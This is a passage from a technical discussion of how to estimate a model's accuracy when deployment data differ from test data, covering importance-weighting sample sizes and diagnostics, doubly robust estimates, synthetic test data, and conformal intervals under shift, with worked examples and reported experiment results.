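Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, measure the shift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D = D(Q\,\|\,P) = E_Q[\log w(x)],$$

which is the average, over deployment cases, of the natural logarithm of the weight. It is zero when the two distributions are the same. Their main theorem puts the number of test cases needed at roughly exp(*D*). The reason is that a case with weight *w* is *w* times rarer in the test data than in deployment. A typical deployment case has a weight of around exp(*D*), so a test set much smaller than that will probably contain few cases like the ones that fill deployment.

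More exactly, if *n* = exp(*D* + *t*) for some positive *t*, then

$$E\,|\hat{A}_w - A_Q| \le \sqrt{A_Q}\left(e^{-t/4} + 2\sqrt{\Pr\nolimits_Q[\log w > D + t/2]}\right).$$

The right-hand side is small when *t* is large compared with the scatter of log *w* among deployment cases. If *n* is instead smaller than exp(*D*) by a similar margin, the average weight, which should be 1, will very probably be too low.

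Chatterjee and Diaconis illustrate this with a count of successes in 100 trials. Each trial succeeds with probability 0.5 under P and 0.7 under Q. Then

$$D = 100\left(0.7\log\frac{0.7}{0.5} + 0.3\log\frac{0.3}{0.5}\right) \approx 8.2, \qquad e^D \approx 3{,}700,$$

$$E_P[w^2] = \left(\frac{0.7^2}{0.5} + \frac{0.3^2}{0.5}\right)^{100} = 1.16^{100} \approx 2.8 \text{ million}.$$

A developer who chooses the sample size from the variance would therefore ask for about 2.8 million cases, which would only reduce the standard error of the average weight to 1, as large as the true average. The two criteria differ because the variance depends on the average of the weights in deployment, while the divergence depends on the average of their logarithms. A weight of a billion has a much smaller effect on the divergence because its natural logarithm is only about 21.

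A test set of 3,700 cases is too small. The logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation of about 3.9 among deployment cases, so one standard deviation either side of *D* corresponds to a range of about 80 to 180,000 cases. The highest count in 3,700 test cases is usually about 67, and about 70% of deployment cases have higher counts, so the average weight is typically around 0.4. With 2.8 million cases it is typically around 0.9, which is a fairly good estimate even though the formal standard error is still 1.

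Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) close this gap in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*. For a series of problems in which the shift and the sample size *n* can both grow, they prove that the estimate converges on the truth if and only if the weight of a randomly chosen deployment case becomes negligible relative to *n*. In the example with 100 trials, about 55% of deployment cases have a weight above 3,700, but only about 5% have one above 2.8 million.

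Although the theorem implies a less severe problem than the variance formulas do, the number of cases needed still grows exponentially with the number of independent features that shift, as *Importance sampling for Bayesian inference* (2026) points out.

Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, argues that a small mean squared error is sufficient for success but not necessary, since the mean squared error can be infinite while the actual error is almost always small. He suggests an effective sample size based on the divergence, which in a large sample is *n*/exp(*D*). For the two groups, this gives 405 out of 1,000 cases, while the usual formula gives 120 and the estimate is actually equivalent to about 81. His measure makes more sense when the weights have infinite variance, but it is far too high when there are a few moderate weights.

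### Error bars calculated from the sample

The usual way to check a weighted estimate is to calculate its variance from the same cases:

$$v_n = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)^2\,1[f(x_i)=y_i] - \frac{\hat{A}_w^2}{n}.$$

In the example with 100 trials, the simplest quantity to estimate is the average weight, whose true value is 1. A typical sample of 1,000 cases gives an average of roughly 0.3 and a calculated standard error of roughly 0.15, so the estimate is too low by nearly five standard errors. The actual standard error is 53, but almost all of it comes from cases too rare to appear in such a sample. Chatterjee and Diaconis plot the calculated standard error for samples of up to a million and find that it stays fairly small, even at sizes where the estimate is badly wrong.

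They also prove that this failure is general. For any tolerance ε, *v*<sub>n</sub> falls below ε with probability at least 1 − 4ε at some sample size, and a single upper limit on that size holds for every pair of distributions. The number of cases actually needed has no such limit, so a small calculated variance is necessary for a good estimate but not sufficient. The theorem is mainly of conceptual interest, since for a tolerance of 0.1 the limit is about 2 × 10<sup>303</sup>. It does not cover self-normalised estimates, but the example of 50 cases with none from the rare group shows that their error bars can fail in the same way.

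### The largest weight's share

Chatterjee and Diaconis propose a different check, the share of the total weight that belongs to the single heaviest case:

$$Q_n = \frac{\max_i w(x_i)}{\sum_i w(x_i)}.$$

They suggest averaging this share over repeated samples and accepting the estimate once the average falls below a threshold such as 1%. A developer with one test set has only one value of it. In the example with 100 trials, the heaviest of 1,000 cases typically has over a third of the total weight, which clearly indicates a problem that the calculated standard error did not reveal. In the two-group example with 1,000 cases, the share is about 2%, so the developer would need about 2,000 cases to meet the 1% threshold. The inverse of this share is the alternative effective sample size from the previous section, which *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) describes as more conservative than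 the usual one.

Chatterjee and Diaconis prove in general that a good estimate requires the largest share of the total weight held by any test case to be small. For the converse, that a small share implies a good estimate, they have only a heuristic argument, which they make rigorous for certain families of distributions, and they give a counterexample. In it, P is uniform on the whole numbers from 1 to *N*, while Q gives slightly more than half its probability to *N* and spreads the rest evenly over the others. The weight is then (*N* + 1)/2 for *N* and 1/2 for every other number. With *N* at a million and 10,000 test cases, there is a 99% chance that *N* never comes up. All the weights in the sample are then equal and the largest share is 0.01%, yet the sample contains nothing from half of deployment. A developer could detect the gap from the average weight of 0.5, but only if they knew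 the weights exactly and not just up to a constant factor.

Another check estimates how heavy the tail of the weights is. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to the largest weights (about the top 95 of 1,000). Its shape parameter *k* is higher for heavier tails, and the weights have finite variance only when *k* is below 0.5. In the paper's simulations, estimates remained useful up to a *k* of about 0.7 and were unreliable above that. *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026) uses a stricter limit for small samples, 1 − 1/log<sub>10</sub>(*n*), which is 0.67 for 1,000 cases and 0.5 for 100. The check is worth running, but like the others it uses only the weights in the sample, so it cannot detect kinds of cases that are missing from the sample.

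### Weights estimated with error

So far we have assumed that the weights are correct, but in practice a developer usually has to estimate them, often by training a second classifier to tell test inputs from deployment inputs. If that classifier gives an input the probability π(*x*) of coming from the test data, the input's weight is proportional to (1 − π(*x*))/π(*x*). Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift*, prefer this method to estimating two separate densities, which becomes difficult with even a moderate number of features.

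If the developer uses ŵ instead of *w*, the weighted average of right answers has a bias of

$$E_P[(\hat{w}(x) - w(x))\,a(x)].$$

This is a minor problem with two known groups. A developer who counts the groups in 100 unlabelled deployment cases will estimate the 40% share with a standard error of 4.9 points, which adds about 1 point of error to the accuracy estimate. If the developer believed the share was 30%, the estimated accuracy would be 84% instead of 82%.

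With many features, the developer also has to choose a form for the weights, and the wrong form causes a bias that more data will not remove. Morrison and colleagues ran a simulation with ten features, in which the chance that a case belonged to the test population depended on the squares of three of them. A weighting model without the squared terms gave a biased estimate. Flexible machine-learning models don't require the developer to choose a form, but they converge more slowly, and with them the usual confidence intervals for a weighted estimate are no longer valid. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much of the existing work assumes either that the weights have an upper limit or that the developer knows them exactly, which leaves out the hardest case, where the weights are unbounded and have to be estimated.

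### Missing overlap

Better weight estimates don't help with deployment cases that the test data cannot contain. If such cases make up a tenth of deployment and the model is 85% accurate on the rest, its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 76.5% to 86.5%. Only labels for the missing cases, or an assumption about them, can narrow that range.

Adding input features can make covariate shift more plausible, but it also makes overlap less plausible. If hospitals differ in their patients' ages and the label depends on age, including age among the inputs helps keep the relation between inputs and label the same across hospitals. The same goes for medical history, equipment and anything else that might matter. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes the same tension in studies of treatments, where recording more characteristics makes it easier to predict who received the treatment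 and so makes overlap less plausible. Similarly, more features make it easier to tell a test case from a deployment case.

*Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) shows how demanding the condition becomes. A simple version of the argument applies to test sets. Suppose no weight exceeds *M*, and the features are uncorrelated in the test data, each with a standard deviation of 1. If δ<sub>j</sub> is the change in the mean of feature *j*, then

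$$\sum_j \delta_j^2 \;\le\; E_P[(w-1)^2] \;\le\; M - 1.$$

If the largest weight is 20, the root-mean-square shift in the features' means is at most 0.44 standard deviations with 100 features and 0.044 with 10,000. A developer who assumes bounded weights on thousands of unrelated features therefore in effect assumes that their means hardly shift on average.

### Two hospitals with the same inputs

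Weighting the test set cannot correct for concept shift, in which the right answers change. If this lowers the model's accuracy on the rare group from 70% to 50% in deployment, its overall accuracy is 74%, but the test estimate with perfect weights is still 82%.

Unlabelled deployment data cannot reveal this. Suppose a model diagnoses an infection in every patient who has a fever and in nobody else. Its developers test it on 1,000 patients, 60% of whom have a fever. Two hospitals then adopt it, and in both, 36% of patients have a fever.

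| Per 1,000 patients | Fever, infected | Fever, not infected | No fever, infected | No fever, not infected | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 450 | 150 | 50 | 350 | 800 |
| Hospital A | 270 | 90 | 80 | 560 | 830 |
| Hospital B | 90 | 270 | 10 | 630 | 720 |

Hospital A has covariate shift. Fever is rarer there, but a patient with a fever is as likely to be infected as in the test data (75%). Hospital B has label shift. Infection is rarer there, but infected and uninfected patients are as likely to have a fever as in the test data (90% and 30%). The developers have the same test data and see the same inputs in both hospitals, so any method that uses only these must give the same estimate for both. Weighting by fever gives an accuracy estimate of 83%, which is right for A, and weighting by infection gives 72%, which is right for B. Choosing the wrong weighting therefore makes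 the estimate 11 points too low for A or 11 points too high for B. Collecting more patients without diagnoses would only measure the 36% fever rate more precisely.

Other results are also possible. Without any assumption about labels, the model's accuracy in a hospital with these inputs could be as low as 0% or as high as 100%.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that even with perfect knowledge of the test distribution and of the deployment inputs, nobody can work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier unless assumptions about the shift determine how labels relate to inputs in deployment. No single method can therefore work for every kind of shift. The paper gives an example in which covariate shift and label shift fit the same data but lead to different error rates. *The Label Complexity of Useful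 Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about methods that output a set of possible labels with a guarantee that it includes the right one at a given rate in every class.

The assumption can be weaker than pure covariate or label shift. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) lets the label and a few features shift together, but assumes that the distribution of the remaining features given the label and shifted features stays the same. If that distribution differs enough between combinations of label and shifted features, the deployment inputs determine the label distribution. The inputs do not determine it if every feature may shift.

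A few labels can be enough to choose between specific assumptions. About 75% of fever patients are infected in hospital A and 25% in hospital B, so diagnosing ten fever patients would usually show which situation applies. Ruling out every other kind of concept shift is much harder, and a developer who wants to do that may as well label a random sample of deployment cases and measure accuracy directly.

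### Clipping the weights

The following remedies reduce noise or protect against errors in the weights, but each has drawbacks. Clipping replaces every weight above some limit with the limit. In the two-group example, limiting the weights to 10 cuts the standard error of the self-normalised estimate from 4.3 points to 2.8. But the rare group now has a quarter of the total weight instead of 40%, so the average estimate is 85% instead of 82%. The total error, which combines this bias with the standard error, is 4.1 points, hardly better than the original 4.3. The bias also moves the estimate back towards the original test score, which the weights were meant to correct.

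Vehtari and colleagues describe a rule due to Ionides that limits each weight to √*n* times the average weight. This guarantees a finite variance, and the limit rises with the sample size so that the estimate still converges on the truth. For 1,000 cases the limit is about 32 times the average weight, so the rule would not change any weights in the two-group example. Their own method replaces the largest weights with values from the fitted Pareto curve, which keeps some heavier than others and causes less bias than cutting them all to the same level. They compared raw, clipped and smoothed weights on two exponential distributions that differed threefold in scale. Estimates from the raw weights still made large jumps after 100,000 draws, while the clipped and smoothed weights gave much steadier results.

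### Weighting on fewer features

Only some of the features that shift will affect the model's errors. Morrison and colleagues call these "prediction error modifiers". Weighting on them alone can give a much more precise estimate than weighting on every feature that shifts, as in the earlier example of twenty shifting features. It causes no bias if the model's accuracy doesn't depend on the others.

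It is hard to know which features matter. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) studies weights on a compressed representation of the inputs. In its model, ignoring a relevant shift causes bias, and weighting an irrelevant one adds noise. With Mandoline, a 2021 method, the weights are instead based on slices the developer defines, such as night-time photographs or patients over 65. This uses the developer's knowledge of what has changed and keeps the number of distinct weights small, but it misses any change within a slice. If the patients over 65 are mostly in their sixties in the test set and mostly in their eighties in deployment, correcting for the share over 65 does not correct for that shift.

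### Control variates and a model of the loss

A control variate can, in principle, reduce noise without this kind of bias. Kouw and colleagues use the difference between the weights' sample average and 1. The estimate stays unbiased if the developer fixes the control variate's coefficient in advance, but estimating the coefficient from the same data adds a bias that shrinks like 1/*n*. The bigger limitation is that the method assumes that the weights' true average is 1, so it cannot correct wrong weights. In Kouw and colleagues' example, the variance also still grows without limit as the test data become narrower, though more slowly than without the control variate.

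A control variate that closely tracks the quantity of interest can do much more. Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond exponential tilting*, estimate the probabilities of very rare events in physical simulations. Their control variate is a simplified version of the event, one whose probability they can calculate exactly. The relative error of the ordinary weighted estimate keeps growing as the event becomes rarer, but with the control variate it stays bounded, apart from a technical truncation that rarely has any effect.

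A developer can build something similar by predicting where the model will be right. Let ĥ(*x*) be an estimate, fitted to labelled test cases, of the probability that the model is right on input *x*. Its average in deployment requires no labels. With *m* unlabelled deployment inputs *z*<sub>j</sub>, Morrison and colleagues' doubly robust estimate, rewritten for accuracy, is

$$\hat{A}_{DR} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\hat{h}(z_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat{w}(x_i)\big(1[f(x_i)=y_i] - \hat{h}(x_i)\big).$$

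The first sum is the predicted accuracy in deployment. The second uses the labelled test cases to correct the prediction's errors. If ĥ is right, those errors average zero whatever the weights are. If the weights are right, any mistake in ĥ cancels between the two sums. For fixed ŵ and ĥ, the bias is

$$E_P\big[(w(x) - \hat{w}(x))\,(\hat{h}(x) - a(x))\big],$$

a product of the two errors. Suppose the developer in the two-group example gives the rare group a weight of 15 instead of 20, and thinks the model is 75% accurate on it instead of 70%. Weighting alone gives 84%, and so does the predicted accuracy alone. The doubly robust estimate is 82.5%, only half a point too high. Because the errors multiply, the developer can also use flexible models that converge too slowly for either approach on its own and still get valid confidence intervals, under some technical conditions.

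Morrison and colleagues ran simulations, and the results matched the theory. They estimated the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better. The plain test average was 12% too low. The doubly robust estimate was unbiased when either model was correct. When both were wrong, it was biased, as were all the other estimates. When both models were flexible, its bias was 1.1%.

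They then applied the method to a model that predicts lung cancer. The labelled data came from 25,825 participants in a large US screening trial, half of whom they kept for testing. Trial participants were more educated and less ethnically diverse than the wider population eligible for screening. The researchers represented that population with 189 people from a national health survey.

| Method | Estimated Brier score | Standard error |
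|---|---|---|
| Weighting | 0.052 | 0.0075 |
| Model of the loss | 0.049 | 0.0049 |
| Doubly robust | 0.049 | 0.0067 |

All three estimates were substantially higher than the plain test average, so the model probably does worse in the wider population than in the trial. The estimate based on a model of the loss had the smallest standard error, but it has no protection if the loss model is wrong. The doubly robust estimate has some protection, but its standard error is larger, though still smaller than that of the weighted estimate. Even with nearly 13,000 test cases, the doubly robust estimate's 95% interval runs from about 0.036 to 0.062. The survey did not record who later developed cancer, so nobody can check which estimate was closest.

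All three methods also assume overlap and covariate shift. For the fever model, even perfect estimates of the weights and of the accuracy for each kind of input would give a doubly robust estimate of 83% in both hospitals, though the model is right about only 72% of patients in one of them.

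## Controlled experiments: shifts imposed on data with a known answer

Nobody can check the estimates for the lung cancer model, but experimenters can avoid this problem by creating the shift themselves. They train a model on one part of a large labelled dataset, set aside a small part as the test set, and hide the rest. They then impose a known shift on the hidden part, measure the model's accuracy there, and compare it with each method's estimate from the small test set. The imposed shift may not be realistic.

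### Synthetic test data

Van Breugel and colleagues used this design to argue that developers should often test on synthetic data instead of real data. The test average is noisy for small groups, and models also tend to perform less consistently on them, so the estimate is least reliable where developers most need it. Reweighting and resampling real test data to account for a shift have the same problem.

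Their method, 3S Testing, trains a generative model on the test set, uses it to produce many artificial cases of the required kind, and measures the original model's accuracy on them. The generator is CTGAN, a neural network for tabular data. Because it learns only from the test set, it adds no new information, and van Breugel and colleagues acknowledge that it seems counterintuitive for the artificial cases to improve the estimate. They argue that a generator can learn a pattern from the whole test set and apply it where cases are sparse. In their illustration, a rare class has the same shape as a common class but in a different place, so the generator needs only a few rare cases to learn the offset.

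This reduces variance but risks bias, because the estimate is right only if the rare cases resemble the others in the way the generator requires. 3S is similar in this respect to the loss model in the previous section, but it lacks the weighted correction that makes the doubly robust estimate safer.

To produce a shift, the developer chooses some variables *x*<sub>c</sub> and gives them a new distribution. The generator then fills in the remaining variables *r*:

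$$q(x_c, r) = q(x_c)\,p(r \mid x_c).$$

The shift is covariate shift if *x*<sub>c</sub> contains all the inputs, and label shift if it contains only the label. The method does not cover concept shift.

The first experiments looked at small groups without any shift. In each of ten repetitions, van Breugel and colleagues trained the model on 8,400 cases, used 2,100 as the test set and took the model's performance on another 19,600 as the correct answer. For groups that combined two characteristics, such as race and sex, estimates from the real test cases were off by an average of 20.3 points. Estimates from the synthetic cases were off by 11.9 points, which is still a large error.

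### Five datasets with simulated shifts

The shift experiments used five datasets: Adult (which records people's circumstances and whether they earn over $50,000), Support, Bank, Drug, and SEER, a US register of prostate cancer patients. Each shift changed the mean of one feature but not the distribution of everything else given that feature. Van Breugel and colleagues grouped the shifts by whether the new mean fell below the feature's lower quartile, between the quartiles, or above the upper quartile. The table gives the average error of rejection sampling, in percentage points of accuracy.

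| Dataset | All shifts | Mean moved below lower quartile | Mean stays between quartiles | Mean moved above upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 15.9 | 10.5 | 17.9 | 18.6 |
| Support | 25.1 | 27.8 | 24.2 | 22.3 |
| Bank | 18.9 | 18.9 | 20.1 | 18.3 |
| Drug | 20.1 | 21.7 | 21.0 | 18.2 |
| SEER | 20.0 | 20.3 | 23.6 | 18.6 |

On Adult, synthetic data had an average error of 2.6 points, compared with 15.9 for rejection sampling and 5.9 for a much simpler method, which applied a mean shift to the real test data. Because the mean shift already removed most of rejection sampling's error, the fairest measure of what the generator added on Adult is the drop from 5.9 to 2.6.

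In van Breugel and colleagues' table, the error averaged over the five datasets was larger for the small shifts in the middle column (21.4 points) than for large downward shifts (19.8) or large upward ones (19.2). This is contrary to their expectation that the problems with real data would be worst for large shifts, as the theory would suggest.

The errors for small shifts are also far bigger than the theory predicts. Moving the mean of a normally distributed feature to its quartile shifts it by 0.67 standard deviations, which reduces the effective sample size to about 63% of the test set. With 2,100 test cases, an accuracy estimate should then be off by about one percentage point. The average error was 16 points, roughly what a developer would get from testing an 85% accurate model on four cases.

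The appendix of *Can You Rely on Your Model?* suggests a partial explanation. The procedure fits a kernel density estimate, a kind of smoothed histogram, to the feature, shifts that curve, and uses the ratio of the two curves as the weight. It then draws repeatedly from the same cases, using rejection sampling, until the new test set reaches the desired size. Because one case can enter many times, this is resampling with replacement, and the appendix notes that it amounts to importance weighting. The appendix also notes that a small test set is not enough to estimate the density accurately.

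Estimated densities can produce extreme weights even when the mean barely moves. The Adult dataset records weekly working hours from 1 to 99. Suppose half the people in a test set of 2,100 report exactly 40 hours and only two report 41. Moving the whole distribution up by one hour gives those two people a weight of about 500 each, and they make up half of the resampled test set. Whether this happened depends on how heavily the kernel smoothed the spikes. It would explain the flat pattern in the table, which sorts shifts by how far the mean moves. The noise depends on the variance of the weights, which can have little relation to that distance when a feature has spikes.

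The table is therefore good evidence that this resampling procedure was unreliable on these datasets at every size of shift, but it is not evidence that the error grows with the shift. It probably also overstates how badly careful reweighting would perform after a small shift.

The "known" answers have weaknesses too. Van Breugel and colleagues produced them by running the same resampling procedure on the large hidden set, with shifts that covered the feature's whole range. If the mean age in Adult moves close to 90, the highest age in the data, about half of the shifted distribution lies above that age, where there are no people, and the answer depends on a handful of the oldest people. The answers on Adult were probably stable on average, since no method could have matched erratic answers to within 2.6 points.

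More importantly, the answers and the generator are both based on the assumption that one feature's distribution changes while everything else depends on that feature exactly as before. The experiment therefore tests whether CTGAN learned those relationships, but not whether they hold under real shifts. This doesn't favour 3S over rejection sampling, which makes the same assumption, but it makes 2.6 points an optimistic figure for a real deployment.

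### From American to British patients

A second experiment used a real shift. Van Breugel and colleagues trained seven kinds of model to predict deaths among prostate cancer patients in SEER, then tried to estimate the models' accuracy on CUTRACT, a British dataset with the same features. 3S and rejection sampling used the British distribution of only a few features, such as age. An error of 0.2 here means 20 percentage points.

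| Model | US test set | Rejection sampling | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 0.207 | 0.028 | 0.051 |
| Bagging | 0.327 | 0.298 | 0.012 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.207 | 0.096 | 0.030 |
| Neural network | 0.170 | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| Random forest | 0.346 | 0.373 | 0.015 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.233 | 0.213 | 0.020 |
| Logistic regression | 0.211 | 0.094 | 0.029 |
| Mean, as published | 0.258 | 0.180 | 0.023 |

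(The seven errors for rejection sampling average 0.159, not the published mean of 0.180, so the published means may include a model that the table omits.) Three other methods, two based on the models' confidence and one on weighting slices of the data, had access to all the British inputs, but their mean errors were still 0.20 to 0.25.

The plain US test set gave badly wrong estimates for every model. Rejection sampling improved on it for six of the seven, and for AdaBoost it beat the synthetic data. But rejection sampling failed almost completely for bagging, random forests and nearest neighbours. Having too few relevant patients would probably have affected the seven models more evenly if it were the only cause. A more likely cause is bias that remains after matching a few features, which seems to have affected some kinds of model much more than others. However, Van Breugel and colleagues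 report that rejection sampling also had major problems with variance, and that its estimates improved more slowly than those of 3S as they added British features.

The result for synthetic data is impressive, but it may reflect a flaw in the generator. An imperfect generator tends to blur the relation between inputs and labels, which makes any model look less accurate. If the models were also less accurate in Britain, this blurring would move the estimate toward their true accuracy there even if the generator had not captured the shift. Scoring the models on synthetic American patients, with no shift, would help to check this, because without blurring those scores should match the scores on real American patients.

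The experiment also removed a real difference between the countries, their survival rates. About 94% of the patients in SEER survived, but van Breugel and colleagues selected 10,000 who had died and 10,000 who had not, and balanced the British data with 1,000 of each. They were therefore trying to predict accuracy on an artificial population in which half the patients had died, not the accuracy a British hospital would see.

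### How far the result depends on the generator

The appendix compares CTGAN with two other generators, a normalizing flow and a variational autoencoder called TVAE, on the racial groups in Adult, using the same training settings for all three. Accuracy estimates from the flow and TVAE were wrong by 16 to 38 points. CTGAN's estimates were within 3 points for four of the five groups but off by 17.6 points for the fifth.

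That group makes up 9% of the data, or about 190 of 2,100 test cases. For a model with an accuracy of around 85%, averaging over those real cases would typically be off by about two points. The spread of CTGAN's error on the group was only 0.3 points, so the error was a consistent bias, which is the main risk of replacing a noisy estimate with a smooth one.

Developers can screen generators before using them. Van Breugel and colleagues chose CTGAN because it had the lowest maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between the synthetic and real data. But small differences in such measures can matter a great deal. The flow's estimates were useless, although its discrepancy was only 0.0034, compared with 0.0014 for CTGAN.

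*Can You Rely on Your Model?* also lists cases in which 3S does not help. With plenty of real data, it is no more accurate than an ordinary test. With fewer than ten real cases from a group, its uncertainty intervals span 10 to 20 points, and the appendix recommends collecting more data. These intervals come from training several generators and comparing their estimates, but the shift experiments used only one generator and so had no such intervals. When the developers knew the British distribution of only one feature, the assumption about the shift did not hold and the estimate was less accurate.

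Later work has mostly been favourable. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) restates the result with approval and cites related research in which simulated scenes reproduced many of the trends from real tests of object detectors. Neither is a replication on tabular data. *Can synthetic data reproduce real-world findings in epidemiology?* (2025) tests a different kind of generator for a different purpose, by repeating published analyses on synthetic records. For a study with 262 participants and 28 variables, the synthetic records reproduced the main conclusions and closely matched the means, but they matched the standard deviations and subgroup sizes less precisely. A developer who uses synthetic data to test on small groups or unusual values depends most on those details.

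### Binary and continuous shifts

Reweighting did much better in some of the experiments in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022). Thams and colleagues simulated patients with an age, a disease status and possibly a laboratory test, which doctors order more often for sick patients. Because they wrote the simulation, they could generate as much data as they liked from the shifted population and compare the true loss with the estimate from importance weighting. They repeated this 1,000 times for each size of shift.

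When the shift changed how often doctors ordered the test, the weighted estimate stayed very close to the true value, even for large changes. When the shift changed the mean of the patients' ages, which were normally distributed, the estimate's variance rose sharply as the shift grew.

The theory explains the difference. For a patient of average age, the simulated probability of a test is 27% without the disease and 73% with it. If doctors under Q order a test for every healthy patient, a tested healthy patient of average age gets a weight of 1/0.27, or about 3.7. No change in how doctors order tests can produce a larger weight for a patient of that age, because a probability cannot exceed 1. When a normal distribution shifts, the weights have no such limit.

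Thams and colleagues also derive the variance in a case simple enough to solve exactly. The input *x* is normal with standard deviation 1, its mean moves from 0 to *d*, and the "loss" is simply *x*, so the true average after the shift is *d*. The variance of the weighted estimate is

$$\frac{e^{d^2}(1 + 4d^2) - d^2}{n}.$$

They compare it with a quadratic approximation, which uses the test data to estimate how quickly the loss changes for small shifts and then extrapolates. Its variance in this example is

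$$\frac{1 + 5d^2 + \tfrac{15}{4}d^4}{n}.$$

For 10,000 test cases, the formulas give these standard errors:

| Shift *d* (also the true average) | Importance weighting | Quadratic approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.035 | 0.031 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 0.19 |

At a shift of three, the standard error of the weighted estimate is almost twice the true average. The example favors the approximation, though, because the true average changes linearly, which a quadratic can fit exactly. In another simulation, where three features shifted together and the data depended on them non-linearly, the approximation underestimated the loss. For large changes in how often doctors ordered tests, the approximation also diverged from the true loss, while importance weighting stayed accurate.

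In the simulation with three features, clipping the top 1% of importance weights reduced the variance of the estimates but moved the typical estimate further from the truth, as expected from theory.

### Searching for the worst shift

A developer who does not know how deployment will differ may want to find the plausible shift that would lower performance the most. Thams and colleagues tried this on artificial photographs of faces. A generator produced the images from attributes such as age, baldness and lipstick, and a classifier predicted each person's gender. The researchers let the shift change 31 quantities that controlled how often the attributes occurred together, but limited the total change. The classifier's accuracy before any shift was 91.2%.

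Thams and colleagues drew 100 test sets and searched each one for the shift with the lowest reweighted accuracy. The estimated accuracy under the chosen shift averaged 82.1%, but the true accuracy, measured on fresh data from the same shifted distribution, averaged 88.9%. The estimated drop was therefore about 9 points, while the real drop was about 2.

On the shifts that the quadratic approximation picked, importance weighting and the quadratic approximation both had a typical error of about 1.9 points. Importance weighting did worse when it was used to search for harmful shifts. Among many possible shifts, the one with the lowest estimated accuracy probably has an estimate that is low by chance, and chance affects the estimates most where the weights vary most. The search therefore found shifts with noisy estimates instead of harmful shifts. The shifts from the quadratic approximation reduced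 true accuracy by 3.8 points on average and were more harmful than those from importance weighting in 96 of the 100 runs.

This underestimates accuracy, whereas test scores under shift are more often too high. A developer who uses the search to compare models could still reach the wrong conclusion, because the model with the worst result may just have the noisiest estimate.

### Error bars for individual predictions

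Some models predict a number together with an interval that should contain the true value a stated share of the time, such as 90%. Coverage is the share of true values that actually fall inside their intervals. Conformal prediction sets the width of these intervals from the model's errors on held-out cases, so it relies on a held-out set much as a test score does. If P and Q differ, the intervals can be too narrow. Under covariate shift, a developer can correct them by applying importance weights to the held-out errors.

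*JAWS* (Prinster, Liu and Saria, 2022) tested a correction for distribution shift on five public datasets, on subjects from aircraft noise to wine quality. The researchers picked 200 training cases at random and drew the test cases with probabilities that rose exponentially with certain features. Their method, JAW, leaves out each training case in turn, records the error on it, and weights those errors. Its average coverage was above the 90% target on every dataset, with both neural networks and random forests. Without the weights, the same method fell below the target on some datasets.

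JAW's coverage varied more from one sample to the next as the shift grew, which Prinster and colleagues attribute to the smaller effective sample size. As a rough guide, coverage based on *m* equally weighted held-out cases has a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1/*m*), which is about 2 percentage points for 200 cases and 7 for 20. A developer has only one sample, so a method with the right average coverage can still produce intervals that are clearly too narrow.

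Another weighted method splits the 200 cases, using half to train the model and half to set the width. Its coverage was similar to JAW's on average but varied more for every combination of dataset and model. This also fits the explanation, since the method has only half as many errors to weight.

### A ladder of shifts in engineering data

Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, provide a more systematic test of how error changes with the size of the shift. They compared 12 methods for producing 95% intervals on seven engineering datasets, each with a variable along which real use might drift, such as the age of concrete or the speed of a ship. They used three levels:

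- **No shift:** a random split.
- **Soft shift:** the deployment cases lean towards high values of the variable but still overlap with the training data.
- **Hard shift:** the model meets conditions that its training data did not include. On five datasets the variable goes beyond its training range. The other two involve a new type of engine fault and an air-quality sensor's first winter.

With no shift, all the conformal methods had coverage of at least 94.6% on every dataset. Under hard shift, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always give a finite interval. A developer who checked the intervals only on a random split would not have seen this drop.

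Soft shift did less damage on average, but coverage was still low in some subgroups. A group of five neural networks, for example, had coverage of 91% overall and 81% in its worst subgroup. On three of the datasets, the subgroups were bands of the shifting variable, so the worst subgroup was the part of the deployment data furthest from the training data.

The twelfth method weights the held-out errors. If the new case itself has more than 5% of the total weight, the method's 95% interval is infinite, which amounts to abstaining. With equal weights, this happens when there are fewer than 19 held-out cases.

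| Dataset | No shift: effective size | No shift: abstained | Soft shift: effective size | Soft shift: abstained | Hard shift: effective size | Hard shift: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 19 | 31% | 7 | 76% | 10 | 100% |
| Energy | 64 | 0% | 12 | 54% | 47 | 100% |
| Concrete | 73 | 1% | 38 | 26% | 60 | 97% |
| Air quality | 579 | 0% | 125 | 0% | 33 | 68% |
| Naval | 594 | 0% | 130 | 0% | 86 | 100% |
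| Power plant | 593 | 0% | 172 | 0% | 46 | 95% |
| Engine faults | 344 | 0% | 203 | 1% | 367 | 37% |

The soft shift allows a direct check of the theory. Lawal and colleagues put each case in the training source with probability 1/(1 + *e*<sup>1.5z</sup>), where *z* is the shifting variable in standard deviations from its mean, and used the rest as deployment. The correct weight is therefore *e*<sup>1.5z</sup>. If *z* is normal, half of all cases go to each side, and

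$$E_P[w^2] = 2e^{1.125} - 1 \approx 5.2,$$

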